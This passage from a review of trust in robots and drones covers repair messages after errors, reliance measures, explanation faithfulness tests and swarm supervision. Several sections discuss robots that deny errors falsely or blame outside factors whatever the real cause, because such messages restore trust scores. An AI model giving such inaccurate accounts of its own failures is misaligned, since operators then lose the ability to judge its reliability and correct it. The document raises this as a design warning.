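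Besides giving a reason, the longer message is less curt than "I'm busy" and implies that the robot will come later. A fairer comparison would include a polite refusal without a reason, such as "I can't come right now, but I'll come as soon as I can." Another useful test would be a message that adds a time, such as "Guiding someone out. With you in 30 seconds." An operator facing a fire may need the time more than the reason, to decide whether to wait or retreat.

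### Admitting an error or defending a choice

Some harm comes from a decision the machine would make again. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, by Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), 44 students each completed two simulated scouting missions behind a guide that could detect explosives. The guide was a robot for half of the students and a human soldier for the rest. During each mission, an explosive went off harmlessly a few meters ahead.

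The guide then explained the explosion. On one mission, it admitted giving the participant wrong advice and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. In both messages, the guide acknowledged that it had exposed the participant to danger. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, with human and robot guides combined.

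| Explanation | Quality | Before explosion | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When guides admitted the error, trust in their benevolence and integrity recovered almost completely, but trust in their ability recovered only partly. When they defended the choice, trust in their ability also rose somewhat, but trust in their integrity barely changed and trust in their benevolence fell further. The pattern was the same for human and robot guides, though both were characters on a screen. Every group received an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from time passing without another explosion.

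The firefighting robot also defended a choice, but its explanation seems to have helped. It had put a person's life ahead of fighting a fire, while the guide had put speed ahead of the participant's safety. Explaining a decision honestly probably helps only if the operator accepts the priorities behind it. If operators object to those priorities, better wording won't solve the problem, and the designers should reconsider how the machine makes that decision.

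The rise in perceived ability after the guide blamed its sensor is more worrying, because a sensor too weak to detect one explosive may miss the next. Kox and colleagues point out that some participants blamed the sensor but not the guide. That distinction makes sense for judging a soldier's character, but someone following the guide through a minefield depends on both. Perceived ability was still a full point lower than before the explosion, so participants had not ignored the failure.

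### Apologies, denials and promises

Most research on repairing trust after errors tests four kinds of message. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) sorts the results of 22 studies. The table shows how many of those studies gave a clear result for each kind of message used alone. The example messages, from a search drone, are invented.

| Message | Example | Repaired trust | Did not | Damaged trust |
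|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | "Sorry, I missed the hiker." | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Denial | "The map was wrong, not me." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation | "My camera was out of focus." | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | "I'll find the next one." | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Explanations may have a poorer record after errors than in the experiments on detours and refusals because explaining an error confirms that something went wrong, whereas explaining a detour can show that nothing did. One study in the review also found that explanations worked less well after more severe violations.

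Counting positive and negative results is crude, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Esterwood and Robert later did a meta-analysis of 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, comparing repair messages with no repair. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that they found a statistically significant benefit, with apologies and explanations working best. But Esterwood described the effect as "so small that it's not practically meaningful."

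Repeated errors make trust even harder to repair. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) summarizes experiments in a virtual warehouse, where a robot fetched boxes and a person checked their serial numbers. Bringing the wrong box delayed the team and could lose it points. After three such errors, no kind of message had fully restored the robot's perceived ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst. The researchers measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so the results don't show whether the messages worked after the first error and later lost their effect. In a related experiment that measured trust after each error, the messages made a significant difference only after the second error.

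Some studies are more favorable to repair messages. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), justifying a mistake, promising to do better and denying the mistake all helped repair trust. But designers have good reasons to avoid denials and promises. A false denial misinforms the operator about the machine's condition. According to research that *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarizes, trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repair messages.

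A robot may regain trust better by making up for the harm than by talking about it. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly violated people's trust and responded each time with a repair message. Compensation was the most effective response, raising trust and willingness to work with the robot again. A drone could compensate its operator by offering to search a missed area again. In a World Economic Forum article (2023), Esterwood similarly advises that a robot should be sure it has mastered a task before it tries to repair trust, or it may lose that trust for good.

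### Reporting failures while they happen

These messages all come after the harm, but a machine that detects a decline in its own performance can report it early enough for the operator to take over. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) made a robot unreliable at different times during its runs. These drops in reliability affected people's trust, as well as how often and when they switched the robot's autonomy on or off. People's trust was also more closely tied to their own actions than to how well the robot did, so a fall in trust does not only reflect the robot's performance.

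A follow-up study, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), measured trust during the run and tested feedback about the robot's confidence. Early failures lowered trust in a way that a questionnaire after the run did not reveal. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability. An operator may therefore keep relying on a robot for a while after it starts failing, or keep steering by hand after it has recovered.

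The feedback changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot but not how much they trusted it, so trust ratings alone would not have shown that it had an effect. *Designing Robots for Humans*, a presentation by Yanco, a coauthor of the study, describes the new division of control as an improvement. However, workload also rose, and people switched modes more often.

Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. This would save effort, but silence would then mean that all is well, which is safe only if the robot can detect its own failures. The hands-free Ford in San Antonio could not warn about a stationary vehicle that its cruise control was designed to ignore. For failures that a machine cannot detect, the operator needs to know the machine's limits in advance.

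### Aiming for good-enough trust

Webb and Hunt argue that designers should "satisfice" trust, keeping it good enough for the task at hand, instead of trying to restore it to its old level after every violation. The level needed changes with the situation, even when the robot has done nothing wrong. For example, a drone flying close to civilians needs much more trust to work alone than a slow rover mapping an empty building.

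When trust is too low for the task, the team can raise it, for example with an explanation. The team can also reduce the trust that the task requires by giving a person more control. If an operator no longer trusts a drone to choose its own path near a crowd, they can fly it themselves and let it handle only the camera. Webb and Hunt also include "trust dampening," such as a timely warning that the next task may be too hard for the robot. They recommend that teams decide before the mission when control should change hands and who is responsible for what.

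The weak effects of repair messages strongly support this approach. If an apology barely changes trust, a designer will usually gain more by making it easy for the operator to take over. Emergency teams may also have no time to repair trust fully, and a robot that always tries to regain its operator's trust may end up trusted more than it should be.

Handing over control helps only if the operator has the time and skill to use it, and someone who is already guiding a rescue team may fly the drone worse than its unreliable software would. The framework would also have robots estimate people's trust from behavior, such as how often they delegate tasks or how closely their movements match the robot's. This calls for caution, because Desai and colleagues found that feedback changed how people used the robot while their trust stayed the same. A robot that treated every manual takeover as a sign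 of lost trust would sometimes try to repair trust that hadn't fallen.

"Good enough" also needs a definition. The trust a team needs to keep cooperating may be more than a failing robot's reliability justifies. The framework covers this case with trust dampening, but it is still an outline, and Webb and Hunt say the evidence behind its trust measures needs more work. A cautious version would check the robot's reliability first and try to raise trust only if trust had fallen below the level that reliability justifies.

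### When trust should fall

Operators should trust a machine less when a surprise, refusal or error is evidence that it is less reliable than they thought. How much less depends on how much more often faulty machines behave this way than reliable ones.

Suppose 10 percent of drones have faulty navigation. A faulty drone leaves its route on 50 percent of its flights, and a working drone leaves its route on 10 percent of its flights, for good reasons. When a drone makes an unexplained detour, the chance that it is faulty rises from 10 percent to about 36 percent (0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1)), so the operator should trust it less.

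Now suppose the drone gives a reason for its detour, and the operator checks it against the map. If the map confirms the reason for 90 percent of a sound drone's detours but only 10 percent of a faulty drone's, confirmation cuts the chance of a fault to about 6 percent, and trust should recover completely. But if the operator can't check the reason, and a faulty drone would give an equally plausible one, the chance of a fault is still 36 percent. An explanation that restores trust in this case does harm, because it removes a justified doubt without providing evidence.

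Participants in the experiments on detours and refusals were close to this second case. They could not see the riverbed or the person leaving the building, so a made-up reason would probably have worked as well. Their trust was reasonable if they had grounds to think the robot reported accurately, but the experiments did not test whether they would have noticed inaccurate reports.

Choosing messages by how much trust they restore can mislead designers. Webb and colleagues cite a navigation study by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions. Blaming outside factors repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it worst. A designer who followed trust scores alone would therefore have the robot blame outside factors every time, whatever the actual cause. Operators will not always correct for this themselves, since people have followed an evacuation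 robot even after it had proved faulty.

After a real error, a good message may need to lower the operator's trust in one function without lowering it in others. If a drone determines that it flew over a hiker without detecting them, "Sorry, I'll do better" gives the operator nothing to act on. "Thermal camera missed a person on warm rock. Treat the rocky parts of sectors 1 to 3 as unsearched" will probably make the operator trust the camera less and shows them where to send a team.

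## Testing whether operators rely on the system correctly

A warning about a weak thermal camera has worked if operators then recheck what the camera finds and keep using the drone for everything else. To test this, an evaluator needs to know what operators decide when the system is right and when it is wrong, and what they would have decided without it. A trust questionnaire does not measure any of these decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust scores do not reveal whether people rely on the advice correctly. Questionnaires are still worth using because they can help explain operators' behavior.

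### Asking operators about trust

On Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (for "human-robot interaction"), people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be dependable, reliable, unresponsive and so on. The scale has 40 items, or 14 in the short version, and gives a score from 0 to 100 percent. Schaefer intended it for use before and after people work with the robot, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), and the full version is too long to use during a task. Anyone using the short version should list its items, because the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) reports that only 11 of the 14 could be identified from Schaefer's paper.

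The percentages let an evaluator compare operators' expectations with the robot's record. If operators expect a search drone to be reliable 95 percent of the time and it misses four in ten people, they overtrust it. But the scale mostly measures what people think of the robot's performance. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) contrasts it with a scale that measures how people felt during the work, such as whether the robot's movements made them uneasy.

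Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA) has 19 items in six parts: reliability, understandability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, trust in the system, and the person's general tendency to trust machines. The database entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) notes that two items were added after the analysis, so the tests of the questionnaire's quality do not cover them.

Averaging all 19 items mixes people's opinions of one system with their general propensity to trust machines. In an experiment on loan decisions, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found a correlation of 0.77 between this propensity and trust in the system, which means that propensity accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in trust. If one group happens to contain more trusting people, the message it received will look better than it is. An evaluator should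 measure propensity before the test and adjust for it.

The most widely used questionnaire is an older checklist by Jian and others, with seven items about trust and five about distrust. Many researchers reverse the distrust items and average all twelve. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the checklist on 1,485 people and found that it measures trust and distrust as two separate things, so each should have its own score. A single average can hide the fact that an operator has reasons both to trust a drone and to be wary of it.

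Many researchers write their own questions instead of using validated scales. Of the robot studies that *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) reviewed, 26.5 percent used custom questions and 20.6 percent used validated scales. Results from custom questions are hard to compare with results from other studies.

A single question, such as "How much do you trust the drone right now?", is short enough to repeat during a mission. A shorter version asks only whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Kohn and colleagues describe summarizing such ratings as the area under the trust curve, which covers the whole session instead of only its last minute. Two operators may both end at 6 out of 7, but one may have been at 6 throughout while the other fell to 2 after an error and slowly recovered. A single question is less dependable than a full questionnaire,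 though, and each interruption can affect the work being measured.

### Watching what operators do

Behavior is better evidence of reliance than a questionnaire, but the same behavior can have several causes.

| Behavior | What to record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Share of the system's advice that operators follow | Whether they would have made the same choice anyway |
| Override | How often operators take control or reverse an action | Whether the action needed correcting |
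| Monitoring | How often, or for how long, operators check the system | Whether they check out of distrust, habit or boredom |

Kohn and colleagues point out that busy operators may accept advice because they have no attention to spare, and that people rely more on themselves when the risk is high. People with too little to do may check even a system they trust. An evaluator can learn more from operators' checks by penalizing each one, as one experiment did with a 30-second delay.

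Response time is especially hard to interpret because fast and slow responses can both suggest trust. An operator who trusts the system may accept a recommendation quickly, but may also respond slowly to an alarm because they have stopped watching. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that one person may rely on a system they think is trustworthy and another on a system they doubt, and their recorded behavior will be identical.

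People's questionnaire answers agree only moderately with their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, which leaves more than 80 percent of the variation unexplained. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes other studies in which questionnaire answers and behavior did not match, including one whose researchers called the result a "trust reliance paradox."

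An evaluator can learn more by measuring acceptance of good and bad advice separately, as in the experiments on mixed fleets. But an operator who accepts every good recommendation may still have gained nothing if they already had the right answers.

### Whether advice changes minds for the better

To measure what the advice contributed, the evaluator asks for the operator's judgment before the system gives its own, and then lets the operator revise it. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies did this. Ten of the 22 used a pair of measures that Schemmer and others introduced:

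Positive AI reliance = cases where the operator was first wrong, the system was right, and the operator switched ÷ all cases where the operator was first wrong and the system was right

Positive self-reliance = cases where the operator was first right, the system was wrong, and the operator held firm ÷ all cases where the operator was first right and the system was wrong

Research papers usually call these RAIR and RSR. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

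Suppose an operator looks at 20 thermal images and decides whether each shows a person. After each decision, the drone gives its own answer, and the operator makes a final choice. The drone is right on 14 images and wrong on six.

| Operator's first judgment | Drone's verdict | Final decision | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 3 |
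| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |

The operator was wrong and the drone was right on six images. The operator switched to the drone's answer on three of them, so positive AI reliance is 3/6, or 0.50. The operator was right and the drone was wrong on four images. The operator kept the original answer on one of them, so positive self-reliance is 1/4, or 0.25.

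The operator was right on 12 images before seeing the drone's verdicts and on 12 afterwards. The verdicts had corrected three mistakes and caused three new ones, which an evaluator looking only at accuracy would miss. The operator would have been right on 14 images by accepting every verdict.

Both measures are necessary because someone who always follows the drone scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Explanations can also affect one without the other. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in Schemmer and others' own study, explanations affected positive AI reliance but had no significant effect on positive self-reliance.

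Combining good and bad advice in one score can make a persuasive message look informative, because if a system is usually right, any message that makes people agree with it more will tend to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people more inclined to follow the AI's advice in general, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them.

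Neither measure counts the two images that the operator and the drone both got wrong. Such cases could be the most dangerous because nothing prompts a second look, so an evaluator should count them separately. The measures can also rest on very few decisions. In this example, holding firm on one more image would have doubled the operator's positive self-reliance to 0.50. An operator who was never right when the drone was wrong would have no self-reliance score.

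### Explaining drone intrusion alerts

Attackers can interfere with a drone over its wireless link, for example by faking signals or flooding it with traffic. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested ways to explain the verdicts of software that looks for such attacks. They recruited 57 people with some experience of AI, who were not necessarily drone operators, and divided them into three equal groups. Everyone audited the same 20 alerts, six of which the software had judged wrongly. One group saw only the verdicts, another had a dashboard of explanations, and the third could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations.

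However, the behavioral results cannot be used as evidence about drone alerts. Every average, standard deviation and test statistic the paper reports for reliance is identical to one in the 2025 loan experiment by He and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues do not cite. The only differences are in two accuracy averages, whose standard deviations and test statistic still match.

So many matches could not plausibly be due to chance. The test statistic for self-reliance, 38.26, also fits only the loan experiment. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations gives about 38 for that experiment's 306 people but only about 11 for three groups of 19.

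In the loan experiment, people judged ten applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right about seven of them. The table shows three of the five groups. The "chatbot" group used a chatbot powered by a large language model, while the two groups not shown used simpler chatbots with scripted menus.

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (drone paper) | Not given | 4.20 | 4.23 |
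| Agreement with the system (both papers) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Positive AI reliance (both papers) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Positive self-reliance (both papers) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy (loan paper) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy (drone paper) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

If the drone paper's figures were sound, measuring trust alone would have missed its most important result. Trust was almost equal for the dashboard and the chatbot, but people with the chatbot kept a correct first judgment much less often. The accuracy scores would also be less impressive than they looked. Accepting every system verdict, which requires no operator, would have scored 0.70, and the 38 people who had explanations would have done only slightly better.

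The loan experiment supports the same warning. The groups' scores did not differ reliably on the TiA subscales for reliability and trust. The chatbot group scored slightly lower than the dashboard group, though it was the worst at holding firm. Across all participants, those with higher trust scores agreed with the system more often (a correlation of 0.25) and held firm less often (−0.20), so higher trust went with more agreement whether or not the system was right.

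It is possible to work out how often people followed right and wrong advice. If A is the share of right advice that they accepted and B is the share of wrong advice that they accepted, then:

Agreement = 0.7A + 0.3B

Accuracy = 0.7A + 0.3(1 − B)

Solving these equations for the loan experiment shows that, with no explanation, people accepted about 76 percent of the right advice and 70 percent of the wrong advice. With the dashboard, they accepted about 86 percent of the right advice and 85 percent of the wrong advice. With the chatbot, they accepted about 87 percent of the right advice and 93 percent of the wrong advice, so they were if anything more likely to accept wrong advice than right advice.

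Accuracy did not differ reliably between groups, and every group scored below the 0.70 it would have reached by accepting everything. The chatbot group took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group and 22 for the group with no explanation. It was also worse than the dashboard group at identifying the facts that had most influenced the system. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth," in which a fluent answer makes people feel they understand more than they do. The experiment did not test this directly, but the low understanding scores are consistent with it.

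### Checking that an explanation is true of the system

An explanation can be persuasive and still misdescribe how the system reached its decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what influenced the decision, and they can test for this without operators.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a deletion test for explanations from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a verdict. The test ranks the inputs by their estimated contribution, whether for or against the verdict. It then replaces the top input with values drawn from the software's training data, and measures how far the probability of the original verdict falls. It repeats this for the top two inputs, the top three, and so on up to five:

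Δₖ = p(x) − E[p(x with the top k inputs replaced)]

Faithfulness = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ + Δ₅) / 5

Here p(x) is the probability the software assigned to its verdict on the original alert, and E is the average over many random replacements. If the inputs that SHAP ranks highest drove the verdict, replacing them should make a large difference.

Suppose the software gives a 90 percent probability that an alert is an attack. Replacing the input ranked highest in the explanation, then the top two, and so on up to five, lowers this to 70, 55, 45, 40 and 35 percent. The drops are 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, and the score is their average, 0.41. To interpret that score, the evaluator should run the same test on five inputs chosen at random. A random score of 0.05 would show that the explanation identifies inputs that matter, while 0.38 would mean that its top inputs matter little more than random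 ones.

The test can mislead when two inputs carry the same information, because replacing one leaves the software with the other. Replacement values can also form combinations that would never occur in flight, and the software's response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves. Nguyen and colleagues limit each input to valid values, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. They don't report the scores, so readers can't tell whether the paper's explanations passed.

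The test also covers only the SHAP values. The chatbot turned these into sentences, and it could have named the wrong input, reversed the direction of an effect or left out an uncertainty. Operators read the sentences, so an error in them matters as much as an error in the calculation. An evaluator therefore needs to compare a sample of the sentences with the SHAP values they describe.

If a drone explains its own actions, evaluators can run a simpler version of the test by changing the stated reason in simulation. For example, if the drone reports that it is turning back because of a headwind, they can rerun the flight without the headwind. If the drone still turns back, the headwind was not the reason, or at least not the only one.

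A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. "Turning toward a person-sized warm shape" may be exactly why the drone turned, even if the shape is a rock, and the explanation is still good because it gives the operator something to check. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and others on the reverse problem, where correct advice comes with a wrong explanation. An operator who notices the error may reject the good advice.

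### A test procedure

The test has to include errors by the system, since operators can't show good judgment about a system that is always right. These errors should resemble those the real system makes, including some it makes with high confidence. In a study by He and colleagues, 20 people first judged the loan applications without advice and were right about 60 percent of the time. The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI was right 70 percent of the time, which made its advice worth having but not safe to accept blindly. They also randomized the order of the cases for each participant.

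The number of system errors in a test needs planning, because each operator's self-reliance score depends only on the errors that the operator would have avoided alone. If operators' initial answers are right in 60 percent of the cases that the system gets wrong, ten usable cases require about 17 errors. If the system is wrong 20 percent of the time, each operator needs to make about 85 decisions. Making the system wrong more often would shorten the session, but operators might be warier than they would be with the real system. It is usually better to keep the error rate realistic and test more people.

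The evaluator should also vary the system's reliability to see whether operators notice. A simple design tests a reliable and an unreliable version of the system, each with the old message and the new one. A good message should increase acceptance of the reliable version, reduce acceptance of the unreliable one, or both. If acceptance rises equally for both, the message persuades operators without helping them tell the two versions apart.

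In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) had 38 students work in pairs with a software agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. The researchers varied the agent's reliability and transparency. They combined trust surveys with a count of the agent's recommendations that people accepted, and also recorded brain activity. Both reliability and transparency affected trust, and the agent's explanations did not affect mental demand. Few design teams will need the brain recordings, but combining surveys with counts of accepted advice takes little effort.

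The evaluator should record the operator's judgment in every case before showing them the system's advice. When a drone acts without asking, the operator can first see that it has turned and say whether they would let it continue. They then see the reason and decide again, which isolates the effect of the reason. Committing to an answer first may make people think harder than they would on a real mission, where the action and the reason may arrive together. The evaluator can measure this effect by comparing their decisions with those of a separate group that sees both at once.

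Measurements should continue throughout the session. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies treat reliance as fixed, although it may change as people gain experience. An evaluator can divide the session into blocks, ask one trust question after each, and calculate the reliance measures for each block. Half the operators should encounter the system's errors early and half late, because trust ratings taken during a mission can reveal effects of an early failure that a final questionnaire misses. The evaluator can also use a longer trust scale at natural breaks. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) used the 14-item version of Schaefer's scale at five points.

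The people in the test should do the same job as the eventual operators, with the same distractions. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. Students can help eliminate bad wording early on, but their reactions can't show how an experienced drone pilot will respond.

Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator should write down the main measure, the smallest improvement that would matter, how to treat people with no self-reliance score, and the number of participants. Without this plan, the evaluator may be tempted to stop when the results look good, or to report whichever of a dozen measures improved. He and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and calculated that they needed 244 people in four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They recruited 352 and excluded 107, mainly for failing attention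 checks, so it is wise to recruit more people than the calculation requires. They added the language-model chatbot later, outside this plan, so its results are more exploratory.

With 19 people per group, as in the drone study, a comparison of two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Most messages will have a much smaller effect, and detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with the same probability takes about 400 people per group. If a team can't find that many operators, it can have each one try both messages in random order, which usually requires far fewer people, or accept that its test will detect only large differences.

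## Applying the findings to drones and aircraft

Explaining the reasons for a recommendation probably helps people who supervise drones reject bad ones, as it does with ground systems. Trust in a drone also depends heavily on what it can do. But most of the evidence comes from small simulator studies and online games, and little of it covers the conditions that make flying different. The guidance on the timing and amount of messages needs the most adjustment for drones and aircraft.

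### What changes in the air

Operators of fast aircraft have less time to intervene. In the driving simulator, people trusted a car most when it explained an unexpected maneuver seven seconds in advance. A drone flying at 25 meters per second covers 175 meters in that time. It can give that much notice of a planned detour, but not of a swerve to avoid a power line. Asking permission is even harder, because a fixed-wing drone cannot hover while it waits for an answer. The students who chose between unmanned vehicles had up to 25 seconds to weigh the Recommender's advice, during which this drone would fly more than 600 meters. The fuller display those students used may be less useful to an operator who has only a few seconds to read it.

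When a radio link is delayed, every message is old by the time it arrives. In the first RoboLeader experiment, telling people the age of a report undid most of the benefit of giving them a reason, apparently because they couldn't tell what the age implied. Messages from a drone on a slow link still need to include the age, because otherwise the operator would treat an old position as current. Stating what the age implies may also help, as in "Position 20 seconds old; drone is within 500 meters of this point."

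Yanco's advice to give feedback only when a robot is failing is risky for a drone that might lose its link, because the operator can't tell whether silence means that all is well or that the link is down. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme with the same problem, in which a machine sends an update only when its status has changed noticeably since the last one. Over an unreliable link, a drone using either approach would also need to send a regular signal showing that the connection still works. Before takeoff, it should tell the operator what it will do if the link fails, since it can't send an explanation once that happens.

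Williams and colleagues collected trust ratings from 51 people who supervised a simulated formation searching for survivors, and used them to fit a model of how trust changes:

T[k+1] = A × T[k] + B × P[k] + G × w

T is trust at time step k, P is the system's performance and w is the environment. A, B and G take one set of values when performance is good and another when it is poor, so the model can represent trust that falls quickly and recovers slowly. If an operator's trust changes this way, losing the link just after a bad report is especially unfortunate, because the good reports that would rebuild trust never arrive. The study did not compare different messages, so it can't show which ones would help.

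An operator supervising more drones has more messages to read. The full message from the hillside drone takes about 12 seconds to read. If every drone sends one like it every three minutes, reading them takes a third of the operator's time with five drones and all of it with 15. Transparency rarely increased workload in the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, but reading messages from this many drones would increase it.

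Finally, operators often can't see how well an aircraft is doing, and good performance can build trust only if they can see it. In *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, people directing a simulated swarm couldn't clearly perceive how well it was doing the task, so they based their decisions on its physical characteristics instead. Distance also makes it harder to check the reasons an aircraft gives. If a distant drone reports an obstacle, its operator may need a picture of it, whereas the operator of a ground robot can often look at the obstacle directly.

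### Trust in a drone swarm

The most relevant experiments on catching a drone's errors involve swarms, which are groups of robots that coordinate with each other. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) had 32 people supervise a simulated swarm of drones that foraged for targets. The drones sensed possible targets, and the swarm recommended whether to collect each one. The researchers varied how reliable these recommendations were and recorded participants' trust and responses.

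When the swarm was more reliable, people accepted more of its good recommendations but rejected fewer of its bad ones. Reliability had no significant effect on how quickly they responded.

The lower rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors got through. Suppose a swarm makes 100 recommendations. If it is 60 percent reliable, 40 are wrong, and an operator who rejects 80 percent of those accepts eight errors. If it is 90 percent reliable, ten are wrong, and an operator who rejects only half of them accepts five. The team makes fewer errors with the more reliable swarm, even though the operator catches a smaller share of them. That is an improvement if all errors are about equally serious, but not if the operator's job is to prevent a rare disaster.

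Hussein and colleagues also tested whether reliability affects reliance through trust. In its simplest form, this kind of mediation analysis fits two equations:

Trust = a × reliability

Reliance = b × trust + c × reliability

The product a × b is the part of the effect that passes through trust, and c is the rest. This product was statistically significant, which supports the usual assumption that trust helps determine reliance. The support is limited because the researchers controlled the swarm's reliability but only measured trust. Something else that changes with reliability, such as participants' confidence in their own judgment, could have affected both trust and reliance.

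In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (2020), the same three researchers varied the swarm's transparency as well as its reliability, again with 32 participants. Participants with higher trust in the swarm relied on it heavily and responded faster, whether that trust came from its reliability or its transparency. However, they made fewer correct rejections of the swarm's errors when their higher trust was based on reliability, and more when it was based on transparency. In their summary of the experiment, Eloy and colleagues add that trust built mainly on reliability increased reliance more.

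This fits the mixed-fleet experiment by Mercado and others, in which reasons and uncertainties helped people reject bad plans. Hussein and colleagues conclude that a swarm needs to be transparent for people to be involved in its decisions, especially when it is highly reliable. That is good advice because operators who rarely see an error have little else to keep them alert. But the results are correlations from a small group and don't show which information about the swarm was responsible.

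*Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a systematic review that kept 55 of 143 articles, found very little advice on design, so designers will find little guidance on which messages a swarm should send. One sensible approach is to send messages about places instead of individual robots. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) tested a tablet that gave the map coordinates of hazards threatening 20 simulated robots. The operator tapped the affected squares, and the robots avoided them. The 31 participants, mostly students, kept more than half the robots working in nearly 94 percent of tasks. However, the study did not compare the tablet with another interface, so the messages may have contributed little to this result.

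### When people take over from a drone

Operators care about both what a drone is trying to do and how well it can do it. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, studied this with an online game for 400 people. Half believed another player was choosing where the drone went, and the other half knew a robot was choosing. In reality, software made the choices for both groups.

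In each round, the drone chose between two sites, one of which might have more targets but worse weather. Participants either let the drone decide or gave up points to choose the site themselves. In a thunderstorm, the more capable drones succeeded 66 percent of the time and the less capable ones always failed. Some drones also took more risks to reach more targets. Participants saw the results of five searches and then, without seeing any further results, decided whether to trust the same drone with mapping and firefighting.

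Among the 200 people who knew they were working with a robot, both perceived capability and perceived willingness to take risks helped predict whether they would let it decide. Xie and colleagues' model can be written as:

Log-odds of letting the drone decide = 1.36 + 0.94C − 1.80I − 2.35P + 3.99(P × I) + 2.46R

C is how capable the person thinks the drone is and I is how much risk they think it takes, both from 0 to 1. P is 1 if the person prefers the riskier site and 0 if they prefer the safer one. R is any trust that C and I do not explain. Setting C to 0.5 and R to 0 gives these chances that a typical participant would leave the drone in control:

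| Participant's preference | Drone seems cautious (I = 0.2) | Drone seems daring (I = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer site | 81% | 60% |
| Riskier site | 48% | 77% |

These figures are approximate, partly because the model includes the mapping task, where people chose between accuracy and coverage instead of risk and reward. People left the drone in control more often when it seemed to share their attitude to risk. A model using only their overall trust ratings predicted their decisions less well. People who thought they were working with another person reported more trust but were not significantly more likely to give up control.

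The drones never stated their priorities, so participants had to infer them. At the end, between 53 and 70 percent picked the correct description of their drone from four options, depending on the drone's type. A message such as "Choosing the northern site: fewer targets, but clear weather" could make this easier. An operator who knows the drone's priorities can tell whether a disagreement is about the facts or about how much risk to take. Xie and colleagues did not test such a message, and it might not improve performance, because a cautious operator may take over from a capable drone when the risk was worth taking.

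### What pilots want to be told

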